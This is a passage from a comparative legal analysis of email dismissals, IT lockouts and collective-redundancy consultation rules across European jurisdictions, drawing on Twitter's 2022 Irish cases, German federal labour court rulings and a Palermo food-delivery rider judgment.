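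In Italy, notice that reaches the employee's address counts as known unless she proves that, through no fault of her own, she could not learn of it. *Il licenziamento del lavoratore intimato con sistemi di messaggistica istantanea* discusses how this presumption applies to digital messages, and Boccafurni examines a Rome appeal ruling that depended on it. The exception does not protect an employee who deletes the email unread, but it probably protects one whose employer closed her account before she could read it. The employer's access records would be the best evidence of the closure.

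The Spanish case is less favourable to employees. The worker said he learned that his contract had ended from a social security text message on 25 July 2020. His employer had emailed him on 9 July, through the channel it normally used, including for payslips. The court held that he had known since 9 July, even though he had not acknowledged the email, and that his claim was too late. It noted that there was no evidence he had worked after that date. This would prove little about a software engineer who had lost access to her employer's systems, because she could not have worked anyway.

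Twitter avoided most of these problems by emailing departing employees at their private addresses. That works if the address is current and the message does not land in a spam folder. The locked-out Webflow engineer had no message, so under any of these tests he had not yet received notice.

### The same email in seven cities

A hypothetical technology company employs one engineer in each of seven cities through local subsidiaries with about 50 staff each. All seven started in 2020 and have six years' service. On a Friday in December 2026, each local HR manager emails the engineer's private address: "Your role has been eliminated as part of a global reduction. Your employment ends today." The engineers read it that evening. Nobody has held a meeting, asked for permission, consulted a works council or paid anything. The rules on collective redundancies do not apply because there is only one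 redundancy in each office.

| City | Has the contract ended? | Main defects | What the engineer can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin | No | No signed paper; no hearing of the works council, if there is one | A ruling that the contract continues, with wages |
| Paris | Yes | No meeting; inadequate reasons; no notice | Notice pay, severance and damages of three to seven months' pay |
| Milan | Yes, if the employer can prove receipt | Inadequate reasons; no notice | Notice pay and two to 12 months' pay for the poor explanation; six to 36 months' if there was no valid reason |
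| Madrid | Yes, unless a court decides otherwise | Inadequate reasons; no payment with the letter; no notice | If the dismissal is unfair, the employer must choose between taking the engineer back and paying 33 days' salary per year of service |
| Amsterdam | Yes, unless a court annuls the notice | No consent or UWV permission; no notice | Annulment with back pay, or compensation |
| Dublin | Yes | No notice; no fair procedure | Notice and redundancy pay; for unfair dismissal, reinstatement or up to two years' pay |
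| London | Yes, in practice | No notice; no warning or discussion | Notice and redundancy pay; compensation for unfair dismissal, and occasionally reinstatement |

The Berlin engineer has the strongest position on Friday night, but it may not last. If the company consults the works council, if there is one, and delivers a signed letter before the end of December, a valid redundancy would end the contract on 28 February, after two months' notice. A letter delivered in early January would move that to 31 March. The mistake costs the company some salary and perhaps a better severance offer, but the engineer keeps the job only if the redundancy itself is unjustified. The difference between a correct and an unfair dismissal is easier to calculate in Madrid, where the first brings 120 days' pay and the second 198.

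The engineer might do better in Milan than the table suggests. Since a 2024 Constitutional Court ruling, an Italian judge can order reinstatement if the facts behind an economic dismissal are untrue, for example if the company had not eliminated the role.

If an authorised manager in San Francisco sends the email instead, the answer changes most in Berlin, where the email might end the contract after the notice period. The employer would still have to consult the works council and have a valid reason. The EU's rule on the form of notices also applies in Paris, Milan and Madrid, so an employer could try the same argument there. It would probably help less, because a court could well treat the duty to give reasons as part of an employee's protection, and email is not the main problem in those cities. In Amsterdam, the employer would still need permission wherever the email was sent from.

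### The employers' reply: only an announcement

Employers may argue that an email was only an announcement. Whether it was depends mainly on its wording, and courts generally ask how a reasonable recipient would have understood it. In the airline case, the Bundesarbeitsgericht had no doubt that a letter declaring the employment over expressed a decision to end it, even though the date was wrong. Twitter's "Today is your last working day" is similar, though the promise of pay until February leaves room to argue that the contract would run until then. The phrase "potentially impacted", which Twitter used in Germany and Meta in Ireland, is a warning of possible dismissal.

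British tribunals have long distinguished a warning of dismissal from notice of dismissal. In *Morton Sundour Fabrics v Shaw*, a case from the 1960s, an employee left for another job after hearing that his department would close. The court held that he had not yet received notice because the employer had given no date for his dismissal. The rule protects employers who warn people early, but an employee who resigns the day after getting a "potentially impacted" email may lose redundancy pay.

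In France, an employer who announces a final decision before sending the dismissal letter has already dismissed the employee, and sending the letter afterwards does not correct this. NMCG's *Never inform an employee by telephone of his or her dismissal* describes a case that the Cour de cassation decided on 3 April 2024. An HR director had telephoned an employee on the day the company posted his dismissal letter. The company said it wanted to spare him the embarrassment of being dismissed in front of his colleagues. The courts found the dismissal unfair because he had learned of the decision orally before the letter could take effect. In an older case, the court also found an oral dismissal where a manager had asked an employee, during the first meeting, to collect his belongings and return his keys.

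These French cases concern spoken dismissals, but an email that announces a decision without giving reasons has much the same defect. The order of events therefore matters. NMCG cites a 2009 ruling in which the employer posted the dismissal letter on 28 October and a manager sent the employee home two days later, before the letter arrived. The dismissal was valid in form because the employer had sent the letter first.

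In every country, if the email was only an announcement, the contract continues and the employer owes full salary until it gives proper notice and the notice period ends. Where the law requires a discussion first, the employer must also leave the decision open, which is hard to reconcile with "Your role has been eliminated". If the employer then permanently locks the employee out, the employee can argue that the lockout was itself the dismissal.

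## When cutting off access breaks the law

Under employment law, a lockout can be lawful paid release from work, a breach of a contract that is still running, or a dismissal. It is lawful if the employer has given valid notice, keeps paying, and has a right to keep the employee away until the notice runs out. Without that right, the employer is withholding work that it owes her, and she can claim for any loss and sometimes ask a court to let her return to work. If the employer's conduct shows that it regards the contract as over, the lockout is probably part of a dismissal that skipped the required steps.

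| Fact | Points to paid release | Points to breach | Points to dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Employer has given valid notice | Nobody has given notice | No valid notice, but the employer treats the employee as gone |
| Contract | A valid clause allows release | No clause, or an invalid one | A release clause does not help, because it gives no right to end the contract |
| Pay | Full pay and benefits | Pay continues, but benefits or bonuses may stop | Pay stops |
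| Words | A date on which the contract will end | "Potentially impacted", or no explanation | "We acknowledge your resignation" |
| Duration | Until the notice period ends | Until the employer decides something | No end in sight |

Pay usually matters most in deciding whether a lockout amounts to a dismissal, but no single fact is decisive, and the answer can change as the weeks pass. In early November 2022, Twitter's Dublin staff had lost access to their accounts but were still on full pay, and the company had told them that it had made no final decisions. That was hardly a dismissal yet. Whether it was a breach depended on their contracts. Garden-leave clauses commonly apply only once one side has given notice, so Marie Sherlock may well have been right that Twitter had no contractual right to lock people out during consultation, though no Irish court ruled on the point.

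### Two Twitter employees who did not click "yes"

The Irish rulings concern a second round of departures. On 16 November 2022, Elon Musk emailed Twitter's remaining staff under the heading "A Fork in the Road". He wrote that the company would have to be "extremely hardcore", with long hours at high intensity. Anyone who wanted to stay had to click "yes" on a link by 5 p.m. New York time the next day, 10 p.m. in Dublin. Everyone else would get three months' severance.

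Sinead McSweeney, Twitter's global vice-president for public policy, worked in Dublin and did not click the link. She told the High Court that the exit package fell short of her contract and that Twitter had not set out the terms for staying. On 18 November she found she was locked out of Twitter's systems, and an email to her private address acknowledged her "voluntary resignation". Her solicitors protested. According to The Irish Times' *Dublin-based Twitter executive secures injunction to prevent dismissal* (2022), Twitter's lawyers accepted that she had not meant to resign and said the company would restore her access. It did not, and she missed a meeting because she could not enter the building.

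On 25 November, after hearing only McSweeney's side, Mr Justice Brian O'Moore granted a temporary injunction. He barred Twitter from ending her contract, from applying the terms of Musk's email to her, and from telling anyone that her employment had changed. He declined to order Twitter to restore her access because that order would have been mandatory in nature, RTÉ's *Senior Irish Twitter executive secures temporary High Court injunction* reported. Irish judges require a stronger case to order a company to do something than to forbid it. The injunction therefore protected McSweeney's job but left her unable to use her laptop, much the "no man's land" she had complained of.

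The injunction still worked, and when the case returned to court the following week, Twitter offered undertakings to restore her access to its systems and its Dublin office, according to The Journal's *Twitter tells High Court it has restored Dublin-based senior executive* (2022). The Journal's *Irish senior executive settles High Court case with Twitter* reported that the two sides settled in December on confidential terms and that the judge discharged his orders. The case shows that an employee with good lawyers can get quick results, but it produced no final ruling on whether the lockout was lawful.

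Gary Rooney's case did produce one. Rooney had worked for Twitter in Dublin since 2013 and ran the department that bought goods and services and paid suppliers. Twitter had not selected him for redundancy on 4 November. According to the evidence in the Labour Court's *X Internet Unlimited Company and Gary Rooney*, Twitter sent staff a list of questions and answers at 2.19 a.m. on 17 November. In it, Twitter first assured them that Musk's email was genuine, and told them that anyone who did not click "yes" was resigning. Yet Twitter promised only to "liaise" about next steps with staff outside the United States who wanted neither the new terms nor the severance. The severance depended on an agreement that nobody had yet seen, and details of changes to benefits were still to come.

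Rooney did not click "yes". Twitter cut off his access that night, and two days later it emailed him to acknowledge his decision to resign. On 26 November he replied that he had not resigned. He received an automatic reply saying he would get an answer within three working days, but none came. On 7 December Twitter wrote that it had treated his failure to click as notice of resignation. His solicitor wrote twice and got no reply. His pay stopped on 18 December.

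Twitter's best evidence that Rooney had resigned was his Slack messages to colleagues before the deadline. He said goodbye and, in one message, wrote that he had "made the call not to stay at Twitter". Rooney explained that he said goodbye because he expected to lose his access. At first instance, in the Workplace Relations Commission's *Adjudication Officer Decision* of August 2024, Michael MacNamee set the messages aside because the people who ended Rooney's employment had not relied on them. MacNamee wrote that it "would be a different matter" if Rooney had used the word "resign" and the company had acted on it.

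Under Irish law, an employee is expected to resign in unambiguous words, and MacNamee found that Rooney had used none. Twitter's lawyer argued that employers often treat people as having resigned when they stop coming to work. MacNamee answered that employers normally ask absent employees for an explanation first, or warn them what will follow, and that Rooney had tried to work on 18 November but could not get in. Twitter had dismissed him by "accepting" a resignation he had never given. The company also argued that he had caused his entire loss, since one click would have avoided it. MacNamee rejected this because no employee could be blamed for refusing open-ended consent to terms that the company had not spelled out. MacNamee awarded Rooney €550,131, which RTÉ's *Labour Court cut award to former X executive by 63%* described as a record.

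Both sides appealed. On 15 April 2026 the Labour Court upheld the finding of unfair dismissal, ruling that "Resignation is not passive nor conveyed by silence". Nothing in Rooney's contract or in Irish law required him to opt in to a job he already had. The Labour Court inferred a dismissal from the company's unreasonable conduct, although the provision it cited on reasonableness concerns whether a dismissal was fair. MacNamee reached the same result more simply, reasoning that since Rooney had not resigned, the company must have ended the contract.

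The Labour Court cut Rooney's award to €201,458, mainly because it left out his shares. The new award was made up of €169,417 for losses up to the hearing and €32,041 for the next two years. His income in 2022 was about €345,000 with shares and bonus, but only €151,225 without them. He had accepted 11 share grants from the American parent, and the court held him to the terms of ten of the agreements, which excluded the shares from any calculation of dismissal pay. No further appeal was known as of early December 2026.

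Neither decision establishes that a lockout is in itself a dismissal. Twitter argued that losing email access during notice is standard in many technology offices and that Rooney had stayed on the payroll for a month afterwards. Both sides accepted that his employment ended on 18 December, when his pay stopped, not on the night his login failed. Twitter lost because it had treated his silence as resignation. According to its lawyer, about 35 of roughly 270 Dublin employees did not click, and only Rooney claimed unfair dismissal, so the ruling has cost the company little.

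### The right to work as well as to be paid

Outside the Irish cases, the more common dispute is about employees whose employer gives them valid notice and full pay but tells them to stay at home. Older English law generally allowed this. In *Collier v Sunday Referee* (1940), the judge reasoned that a cook who gets her wages cannot complain if her employer eats out. The Court of Appeal qualified the principle in *William Hill v Tucker* (1998). It held that the employer could not keep a senior spread-betting dealer idle during his notice period without a contract clause allowing it, because his post was unusual and his skills needed regular practice. British and Irish employers now routinely put such clauses in the contracts of senior and technical staff. A software engineer without one could make an argument like Tucker's, though it would be harder for someone whose skills are common and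 easy to practise elsewhere.

German employees have a stronger position because they have a right to be given work, as well as pay, while their contract lasts. Personalwissen's *Freistellung vor dem Aus* (2026), a set of slides for HR managers, traces this right to three sections of the Civil Code, including the duty of good faith. Employers had long used a standard contract clause to get around the right by releasing employees under notice from work. On 25 March 2026 the Federal Labour Court held such a clause invalid.

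The employee in that case was a regional sales manager with a company car that he could also use privately. After he resigned with six months' notice, the employer released him from work under the clause and took back the car. He claimed €510 for each of the five months without it. The first court rejected his claim, but the regional court in Lower Saxony allowed it. The National Law Review's *German Federal Labor Court Emphasizes Case-by-Case Assessment of Release Clauses* (2026) explains the Federal Labour Court's reasoning. The clause let the employer release anyone under notice for any reason or none, so it left no room for the employee's constitutionally protected interest in working until the contract ends. That interest normally outweighs the employer's general interest in releasing him.

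The employee has not yet won his money. Even without a clause, an employer can release someone from work if it has overriding interests in the particular case. The regional court had not examined whether this employer did, so the Federal Labour Court sent the case back. The regional court had wanted a concrete reason, such as trade secrets or the risk that the employee would join a competitor, according to Arbeit und Arbeitsrecht's *Formularmäßige Freistellungsberechtigung* (2025). Loschelder's *Newsletter Arbeitsrecht* (2026) describes the new test as not entirely clear from the court's press release, the only text available at the time, and notes that such clauses appear in almost every German employment contract.

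The exception matters in layoffs because employers will nearly always say that the position has gone, and the National Law Review lists the elimination of someone's position among the reasons that might justify release. An engineer whose whole product team has closed would then have little chance of insisting on work, though she would have a better chance if her colleagues were carrying on with the same project. Someone who has received only a "potentially impacted" email has the best case, because her contract is not under notice.

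An employee who wants to return to work during their notice needs an urgent court order, since an ordinary lawsuit would probably outlast the notice period. Most don't try, and they usually object to release only when the employer also takes away something valuable, as in the case of the car. For technology staff, that is more often shares. Rooney's first share agreement, from 2013, ended vesting on the day he stopped active work and expressly excluded garden leave. Twitter promised in November 2022 that shares would keep vesting while people remained on the payroll, but an employee could lose a lot of money during paid release if a company applied the 2013 wording strictly. Garden leave harms nobody only if full pay includes everything the employee would have earned by working.

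### When the lockout is the dismissal

In France, an employer must not announce a dismissal before the dismissal letter, and actions can break this rule as well as words. Taking away an employee's laptop, badge and email account can be evidence that the employer has already decided, as can asking for their keys at the first meeting. The evidence is weaker if the employer says the measure is temporary and actually keeps the procedure open.

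French law lets an employer suspend an employee immediately while it investigates suspected serious misconduct, but this power doesn't apply to redundancy, where the employee has done nothing wrong. Once the employer has sent the dismissal letter, article L. 1234-5 of the Labour Code lets it release her from working her notice, but she keeps all the pay and benefits she would have earned. If the employer locks her out before sending the letter, even to protect its systems, she can argue that it dismissed her orally.

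Spanish courts recognise tacit dismissal, in which an employer never announces a decision but its conduct leaves no reasonable doubt that it means to end the contract. Late wages are not normally enough. Giving an employee no work, paying her nothing and removing her from the social security register would together leave little doubt. An engineer who cannot log in but still receives her salary would probably fail to show a tacit dismissal in the first weeks. She could rely instead on the right to "effective occupation" in article 4 of the Workers' Statute. If the breach is serious, article 50 allows her to ask a court to end the contract with the compensation due for unfair dismissal.

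Tacit dismissal also carries a risk for the employee, because she may not know when the 20 working days for challenging it began. If she waits for an explanation, the employer can later argue that the lockout was the dismissal and that her claim is out of time. Spanish courts reduce this risk by requiring clear conduct, so an ambiguous lockout does not start the deadline. A careful employee would still write to the employer at once, say that she is ready to work, and ask whether she has a job. Rooney's emails and his solicitor's letters served the same purpose in Ireland.

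An Italian court has gone furthest in treating loss of access as a dismissal, in a case brought by a food-delivery rider. Marco Tuttolomondo had delivered in Palermo for Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company, since September 2018. The platform disconnected him on 3 March 2020 and did not reconnect him despite repeated requests. According to his account, summarised in the Tribunale di Palermo's *Sentenza n. 3570/2020* (2020), he had recently asked for protective equipment and better conditions and had threatened to sue. He claimed that the disconnection was a retaliatory oral dismissal.

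Foodinho's riders had contracts as self-employed workers, so the court first had to decide what the relationship really was. Tuttolomondo described how the app controlled the work. Riders could work only in slots booked in advance, and those with the highest "excellence score" chose first. High-demand shifts and efficiency each counted for 35% of the score, customers' ratings for 15%, experience for 10% and restaurants' ratings for 5%. Refusing an order or missing a check-in lowered the score. A rider who was late paying in the cash he had collected was disconnected from the app.

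In November 2020, Judge Paola Marino found that he was an employee and that disconnecting him was an oral dismissal. Under Italian law, an unwritten dismissal has no effect, so he had never lost his job. She ordered Foodinho to take him back. According to L'Indipendente's *Riders, sentenza storica* (2020), he was the first Italian rider to win a full-time permanent contract, with hourly pay instead of piece rates. IREL's *Italy, Judgement of the Court of Palermo, No. 7283/2020*, a university summary, adds that the court placed him on the sixth level of the national collective agreement for distribution and services.

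The judgment is from a first-instance court and does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is sound. Tuttolomondo could work only through the app and earned money only by working, so disconnecting him took away both his work and his pay. Martelloni, in *Il ragazzo del secolo scorso*, argues that platforms exercise disciplinary power by connecting and disconnecting workers. The reasoning applies less easily to a salaried engineer in Milan who is locked out but still being paid. She would have to show that the employer meant to end the relationship, and in 2019 the Corte di Cassazione held that no longer working does not on its own prove an oral dismissal. If her salary stopped as well, she would be close to Tuttolomondo's position and could seek reinstatement. Data-protection regulators have separately pursued several platforms over whether software may lawfully make such decisions.

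### Does security justify a lockout?

Article 32 of the GDPR requires a company to choose its security measures by weighing the state of the art, the cost, the nature and purposes of its data use, and the likelihood and severity of harm to people. The article gives examples, such as encryption and regular testing, and requires that staff with access handle personal data only on the company's instructions. It does not mention departing employees. An employer that left an aggrieved administrator with full control of a customer database, and then lost the data, would have trouble defending itself before a regulator. That risk supports removing the administrator's access to the database, but does not obviously support cutting off everyone's access to email and the staff directory.

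An engineer who can change code on live servers could do serious damage in minutes, while a recruiter with a calendar and a mailbox could do much less. An employer could withdraw administrator rights and access to customer data, block bulk downloads and transfers to outside addresses, and leave people with email, chat and the HR portal. This should be fairly quick where a company already assigns permissions by role.

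Employers can reasonably defend a short, broad block, perhaps for a few days, while they sort out permissions. Mailboxes contain personal data and trade secrets, and a company that cuts hundreds of jobs overnight may not know exactly what each person can reach. Closer monitoring of the people who keep their access is itself intrusive. Article 32 of the GDPR protects only personal data, but trade-secrets law provides a separate justification for blocking access to source code and product plans, because it requires owners to take reasonable steps to keep their secrets. These arguments are much weaker as a reason for shutting people out of everything for months.

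Twitter's conduct in November 2022 does not fit its security explanation very well. An HR director told the Labour Court that staff had posted messages that could be read as threats to the platform and to user data. Yet the company left the remaining staff connected for the 46 hours they had to decide whether to stay, when feelings ran highest, and then cut off those who had not clicked "yes", including the head of purchasing. It promised to restore McSweeney's full access within days of her injunction, which suggests that it did not consider her a particular danger. It may have had better grounds on 4 November, when it was cutting half its workforce and could not assess people individually.

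The German test is more sensible than a general appeal to security. Mondaq's *Paid leave after termination* lists data protection, customer relationships and peace in the workplace as the usual reasons for removing people quickly, but the Federal Labour Court now requires an objective ground in the individual case. An engineer's control over the payment system would probably meet that standard, but a policy of always switching accounts off would not. Even when a lockout is fully justified, the employer must keep paying the employee, and the notice period is not shortened.

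### Works councils and union representatives

Employee representatives need access so that they can talk to the people who may lose their jobs. In Germany, a works council member keeps her seat for as long as her employment lasts, even if the employer has released her from work. The Works Constitution Act requires employers to give the council the IT and communications equipment it needs and forbids them to obstruct its work. Deliberate obstruction is a criminal offence. An employer that locks out a whole department must therefore leave any council members in it with access to the building and to the council's mailbox and files. If the employer fears that one of them will copy source code, it can block access to the code.

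French law similarly separates the job from the mandate. Members of the elected staff committee keep their role while their contracts are suspended, and the employer needs the labour inspector's permission to dismiss them. In the UK, section 188 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 requires an employer planning collective redundancies to give the representatives access to the affected employees, and appropriate accommodation and facilities. Twitter told its UK staff to nominate representatives over a weekend, after many had lost their accounts. A company in that position would have to give representatives another way to reach staff, such as a temporary mailing list to private addresses and a room in an otherwise closed office.

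Unions from outside the company have weaker rights. A German union with members in a workplace can send its officials in after telling the employer, which can refuse only on narrow grounds such as safety rules or the protection of trade secrets. Digital access is harder to get. In January 2025 the Federal Labour Court held that Adidas did not have to give a union the work email addresses of Adidas employees or let it into the company's internal network. It reasoned that the union could collect addresses by asking people at the site. That does not help much when the employer has closed the site and switched off the accounts, as Twitter did, and the union has to find employees through social media, the press or other employees. The UK's Employment Rights Act 2025, by contrast, provides for agreements that give unions both physical and digital access to a workplace.

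## Whether consultation must come before the message

An employer in the EU may tell its staff that it is planning job cuts before it has consulted anyone. But if the cuts are large enough, it may not dismiss anyone until it has consulted workers' representatives and notified a public authority. It may therefore send a "potentially impacted" email if the plan really is open to change, but it may not dismiss a whole department by email on the morning it announces the cuts. Cases are harder to judge when the employer calls its plan provisional but has already named the people and closed their accounts.

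The rules go back to 1975, and the current version is the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 98/59/EC* (1998).

### How many dismissals count

The directive lets each country choose between two thresholds. The first is based on redundancies within 30 days: at least 10 in an establishment of 21 to 99 workers, 10% of the workforce in one of 100 to 299, or 30 in a larger one. The second is 20 redundancies within 90 days, whatever the size of the establishment. Countries may be stricter, and in Germany the rules apply from six dismissals in an establishment of 21 to 59 people.

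An establishment is normally the local office or site, so a company that cuts 10,000 jobs worldwide may not have to consult staff in a 15-person office in Lisbon. In a 2015 case about the collapsed British chain Woolworths, the Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that each shop could be a separate establishment. Staff in the smaller shops therefore received no compensation for the lack of consultation. The UK's Employment Rights Act 2025 provides for an additional company-wide threshold, which the government plans to introduce in 2027.

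Only dismissals for reasons unrelated to the individual count. A company that dismisses 40 engineers for poor performance is outside the directive, unless a court finds that it was really cutting posts. But once there are at least five true redundancies, other terminations on the employer's initiative count too. The roughly 35 Dublin employees who did not click "yes" in November 2022 might have counted under this rule. The Labour Court did not need to decide this, because Rooney had claimed only unfair dismissal.

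### When a plan becomes a decision

An employer that "is contemplating" collective redundancies must start consulting "in good time" and try to reach an agreement. The main question is how much the employer may decide before consultation starts.

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Irmtraud Junk v Wolfgang Kühnel* (2005). Mrs Junk worked for a home-care company in Germany that became insolvent. The liquidator sent her notice on 27 June 2002, to take effect on 30 September, and notified the labour office of 172 redundancies only on 27 August. Most German lawyers thought this was lawful because they took "redundancy" to mean the day the job actually ended. The Court held that redundancy is the employer's declaration that it will end the contract, and that the end of the job is only the effect of that declaration.

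The court reasoned from the words "contemplating" and "projected", which imply that the employer has not yet decided. It also considered the purpose of the talks, in which the employer must negotiate over ways to avoid dismissals. Representatives find it much harder to reverse a decision than to talk an employer out of a plan. An employer may therefore give notice only after consultation has ended. Under *Junk*, a dismissal email sent on the first day of consultation is unlawful however long the notice period is.

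An email that names people without dismissing them is harder to judge. The employer has not formally declared any dismissals, but if it has already fixed the list, the representatives face the same difficulty that worried the court.

### Why head office's decision is no excuse

In a technology group, the parent company usually decides on layoffs and the local subsidiary carries them out. Under Article 2(4) of the directive, the subsidiary is still responsible for consultation, even if the parent withheld information from it.

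In *Akavan Erityisalojen Keskusliitto AEK ry and Others v Fujitsu Siemens Computers Oy* (2009), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled when consultation must take place within a corporate group. In December 1999 the parent's board backed a proposal to withdraw from a computer factory at Kilo in Finland. The Finnish subsidiary then held talks with staff for about six weeks, and in early February it closed most of the business and began dismissing people. The unions argued that the talks were pointless because the parent had already decided in December.

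According to Thompsons' *Akavan Erityisalojen Keskusliitto AEK ry and ors v Fujitsu Siemens Computers Oy*, a summary by a trade-union law firm, the duty to consult begins with "a strategic or commercial decision" that compels the employer to contemplate or plan redundancies. The employer need not have all the information by then and can supply it as the talks proceed. But the court also warned that consulting too early, on a vague idea, would restrict companies and alarm workers unnecessarily. XpertHR's *Akavan Erityisalojen Keskusliitto AEK Ry and others v Fujitsu Siemens Computers Oy* adds that a subsidiary has this duty only once the group has identified it as the one where jobs may be cut. The subsidiary must then finish consulting before it ends any contract, even if the parent has told it to act at once.

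The Finnish Supreme Court applied this in March 2010. According to Mondaq (2010), it found that the parent had made the final decision that led to about 450 job losses before the talks took place, and it held the subsidiary liable. Fujitsu had to pay dismissed employees almost €3 million, according to vLex's *Collective Redundancies*, which is less than €7,000 for each job lost.

In a 2024 judgment about a Spanish hotel group, the Court of Justice moved the start of consultation earlier. It held that the duty to consult arises as soon as a restructuring plan involves job cuts that might exceed the threshold, even if the employer hopes that enough people will move voluntarily to stay below it. De Koster, in *When to start consultations on a prospective and potential collective lay off*, a note for the law firm Bird & Bird, asks whether this demands too much of employers. A company cannot easily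 tell in advance how many people will accept a transfer. But if it could wait to find out, the workers' representatives would have little left to discuss except severance.

In a global layoff, these cases allow the chief executive in California to decide that the group must cut costs and that Dublin will probably lose jobs. The Irish company must then begin consulting. If the chief executive makes a final decision to dismiss 140 particular people in Dublin, the Irish company cannot consult properly but is still liable.

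### What representatives must be told

During the talks, the employer must give the representatives all relevant information, and it must put six things in writing:

- the reasons for the planned redundancies;
- the number and categories of workers who would go;
- the number and categories it normally employs;
- the period over which it would dismiss them;
- the proposed selection criteria, as far as national law leaves these to the employer;
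- how it would calculate any redundancy pay beyond what national law provides.

The employer must also send all but the last item to the public authority. Member states may let the representatives bring in an expert, which could help if the employer has used software to rank people. Works councils have further rights over that practice.

The selection criteria are the hardest item to reconcile with a first-day email. The directive refers to "proposed" criteria because the representatives should be able to change them. If they persuaded the company to give more weight to length of service, it would have to redraw its list, telling some people who received the Friday email that they may stay and some who did not that they may have to go. This is possible, but awkward and probably unlikely once the employer has closed the first group's accounts. The sounder order is to announce the number of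 cuts and the teams concerned, agree on or at least discuss the criteria, and only then identify anyone.

### Notification and the 30-day wait

The employer must also notify the competent authority in writing (the employment agency in Germany, the enterprise minister in Ireland). The notification must give the reasons for the redundancies, their number and timing, and an account of the consultations. The redundancies cannot take effect until at least 30 days after the notification, though a member state may let the authority shorten or extend that period. The authority uses the time to look for ways to help the workers, such as new jobs or retraining. Under *Junk*, the employer may give workers notice during those 30 days, so the wait often adds no delay. An engineer with three months' notice, for example, would be on the payroll for longer than that anyway.

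In Germany, the employer's notification to the labour office decides many lawsuits, because the courts treat a dismissal without a proper one as void. In 2023 the Sixth Senate of the Federal Labour Court came to doubt this rule, because it thought voiding the dismissal was disproportionate when the employer's mistake concerned only the labour office. The court's Second Senate had ruled otherwise, so the Sixth had to ask whether it would change its position, and both senates referred questions to the Court of Justice. The Second Senate suggested a compromise in which the employer could notify late, the dismissal would take effect 30 days afterwards, and the employee would be paid until then.

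The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this question in *Tomann* on 30 October 2025. An insolvency administrator had dismissed a man who had worked for a trading company since 1994, without notifying anyone of the redundancies. The court held that redundancies can take effect only 30 days after a notification, so without one they cannot take effect. It also held that an employer cannot dismiss first and notify later, because the procedure is meant to put consultation and notification before the dismissals.

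In the companion case, *Sewel* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an incomplete notification. The administrator of an insolvent airline had told the agency only that talks with the pilots' committee had begun and would continue. The agency acknowledged receipt and raised no objection. The court held that neither the agency's silence nor its duty under German law to investigate for itself cured the defect. It also held that the stalled 30-day period is merely a legal consequence of the mistake, and that member states must also have an effective measure, such as compensation, that encourages employers to notify properly.

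### The German rulings of 1 April 2026

In March 2026, the Second Senate of the Bundesarbeitsgericht stood by its view in *2 AS 22/23* (2026). The Sixth Senate then decided both cases in the employees' favour on 1 April.

In the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *6 AZR 152/22* (2026), the claimant was a flight captain at an airline with about 348 employees. The airline began consulting the pilots' committee on 15 June 2020. The administrator notified the employment agency on 1 July, before the consultation ended with an agreement later that month. He dismissed her on 29 July, after both steps were complete. The court held that an employer can validly notify the agency only after consultation has ended, because the notification must include a report on the talks. Her dismissal was permanently ineffective, and the administrator could not repair it by notifying again but would have had to start the process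 afresh.

This goes somewhat further than the Court of Justice did. *Sewel* left open whether an employer can correct a faulty notification after the dismissal, because nobody in that case had tried to. The German judges reached their answer by reading the two European judgments together. They also remarked that the Court of Justice had become stricter since *Junk*, whose German text required employers only to have opened both procedures before dismissing. But *Junk* already required employers to finish consulting first, so the change mainly affects notification.

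The administrator argued that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers because the directive only partly harmonises national law. The Bundesarbeitsgericht replied that the Court of Justice had interpreted the directive and had not invented a sanction. For the same reason, it dropped its own proportionality objection, which it had raised only against sanctions. The distinction between a sanction and a "mere legal consequence" makes little practical difference to the employer, whose dismissals are void either way.

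The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *6 AZR 157/22* (2026) concerned the trading company, which had 25 staff and no works council. Its dismissal without any notification was also ineffective. GvW (2026), a German law firm, notes that an employer without a works council need not consult but must still notify. This matters for technology companies with small German offices, such as Twitter, whose office apparently had no council in 2022. If Twitter dismissed more than five people within 30 days in an office of 21 to 59, it had to notify the agency before Tom's letter of 16 November.

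The court had left open whether some errors in a mass layoff notification are harmless, and answered that question on 25 June 2026. An employer had announced 34 dismissals but made only 31 or 32. According to Heuking's *Not Every Error in a Mass Layoff Notification Leads to the Invalidity* (2026), the dismissals were valid because the slightly high number did not hinder the agency's work. Understating the number would probably be riskier.

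German judgments do not bind other countries' courts, but the German reading that consultation must end before notification could cause problems for employers elsewhere. When Meta cut jobs in Dublin in May 2026, it notified the Irish department on the day it emailed staff, at the start of consultation. If an Irish court agreed with the German reading, that notification would be premature. Meta could avoid the problem by filing a full notification once consultation ended, because *Tomann* rules out late notification only after the dismissals.

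### Twitter Ireland, November 2022

Twitter cut about 140 of its 500 Irish jobs. The Irish threshold for an establishment of that size is 30 redundancies in 30 days, so the collective redundancy rules clearly applied.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 November | Twitter's memo to all staff announces cuts to the global workforce |
| 4 November | Selected Dublin staff learn by email that their jobs are at risk; Twitter has already cut off their access |
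| 6 November | A second email calls the selection provisional and promises at least 30 days of consultation |
| 18 November | The enterprise minister, Leo Varadkar, confirms that formal notification has arrived |
| 4 December | Earliest end of 30 days' consultation, if it had begun with the first email |
| 18 December | Earliest date for redundancies to take effect, if the notification arrived on 18 November |

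Varadkar's remark that the notification had come "at long last", reported by Meyer and Walt, was politically fair, but the delay did not necessarily break the law. Irish law then required the employer to notify at least 30 days before the first dismissal took effect, and set no deadline running from the first announcement. Since the Dublin staff were still employed, the two-week delay only moved the earliest possible dismissal from 4 to 18 December. Owen Reidy of the Irish Congress of Trade Unions took a similar view at the time, telling Meyer and Walt that whether Twitter had broken the law would depend on how it proceeded.

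The consultation itself is open to stronger criticism. The law required Twitter to begin consulting at the earliest opportunity, but the company chose whom to lay off before they had any representatives to consult. It never publicly explained its selection criteria. The memo of 3 November shows that head office had already decided on a large cut, and the Dublin list existed within hours. No court ruled on this, but one would probably have asked whether anyone on the list could still have come off it. If not, Twitter had made its decision by 4 November, and the promised 30 days were a formality.

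The breach looks clearer in Spain, where the employer emailed notice to 26 people without a collective procedure. Spanish law requires one when a company with fewer than 100 staff dismisses ten or more. Teresa Ezquerra, a labour lawyer, told El Confidencial that workers whose dismissal is null must be reinstated with back pay. But nobody had sued by the end of November, when the 20-working-day deadline for suing had almost passed.

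### Negotiating in France and Germany

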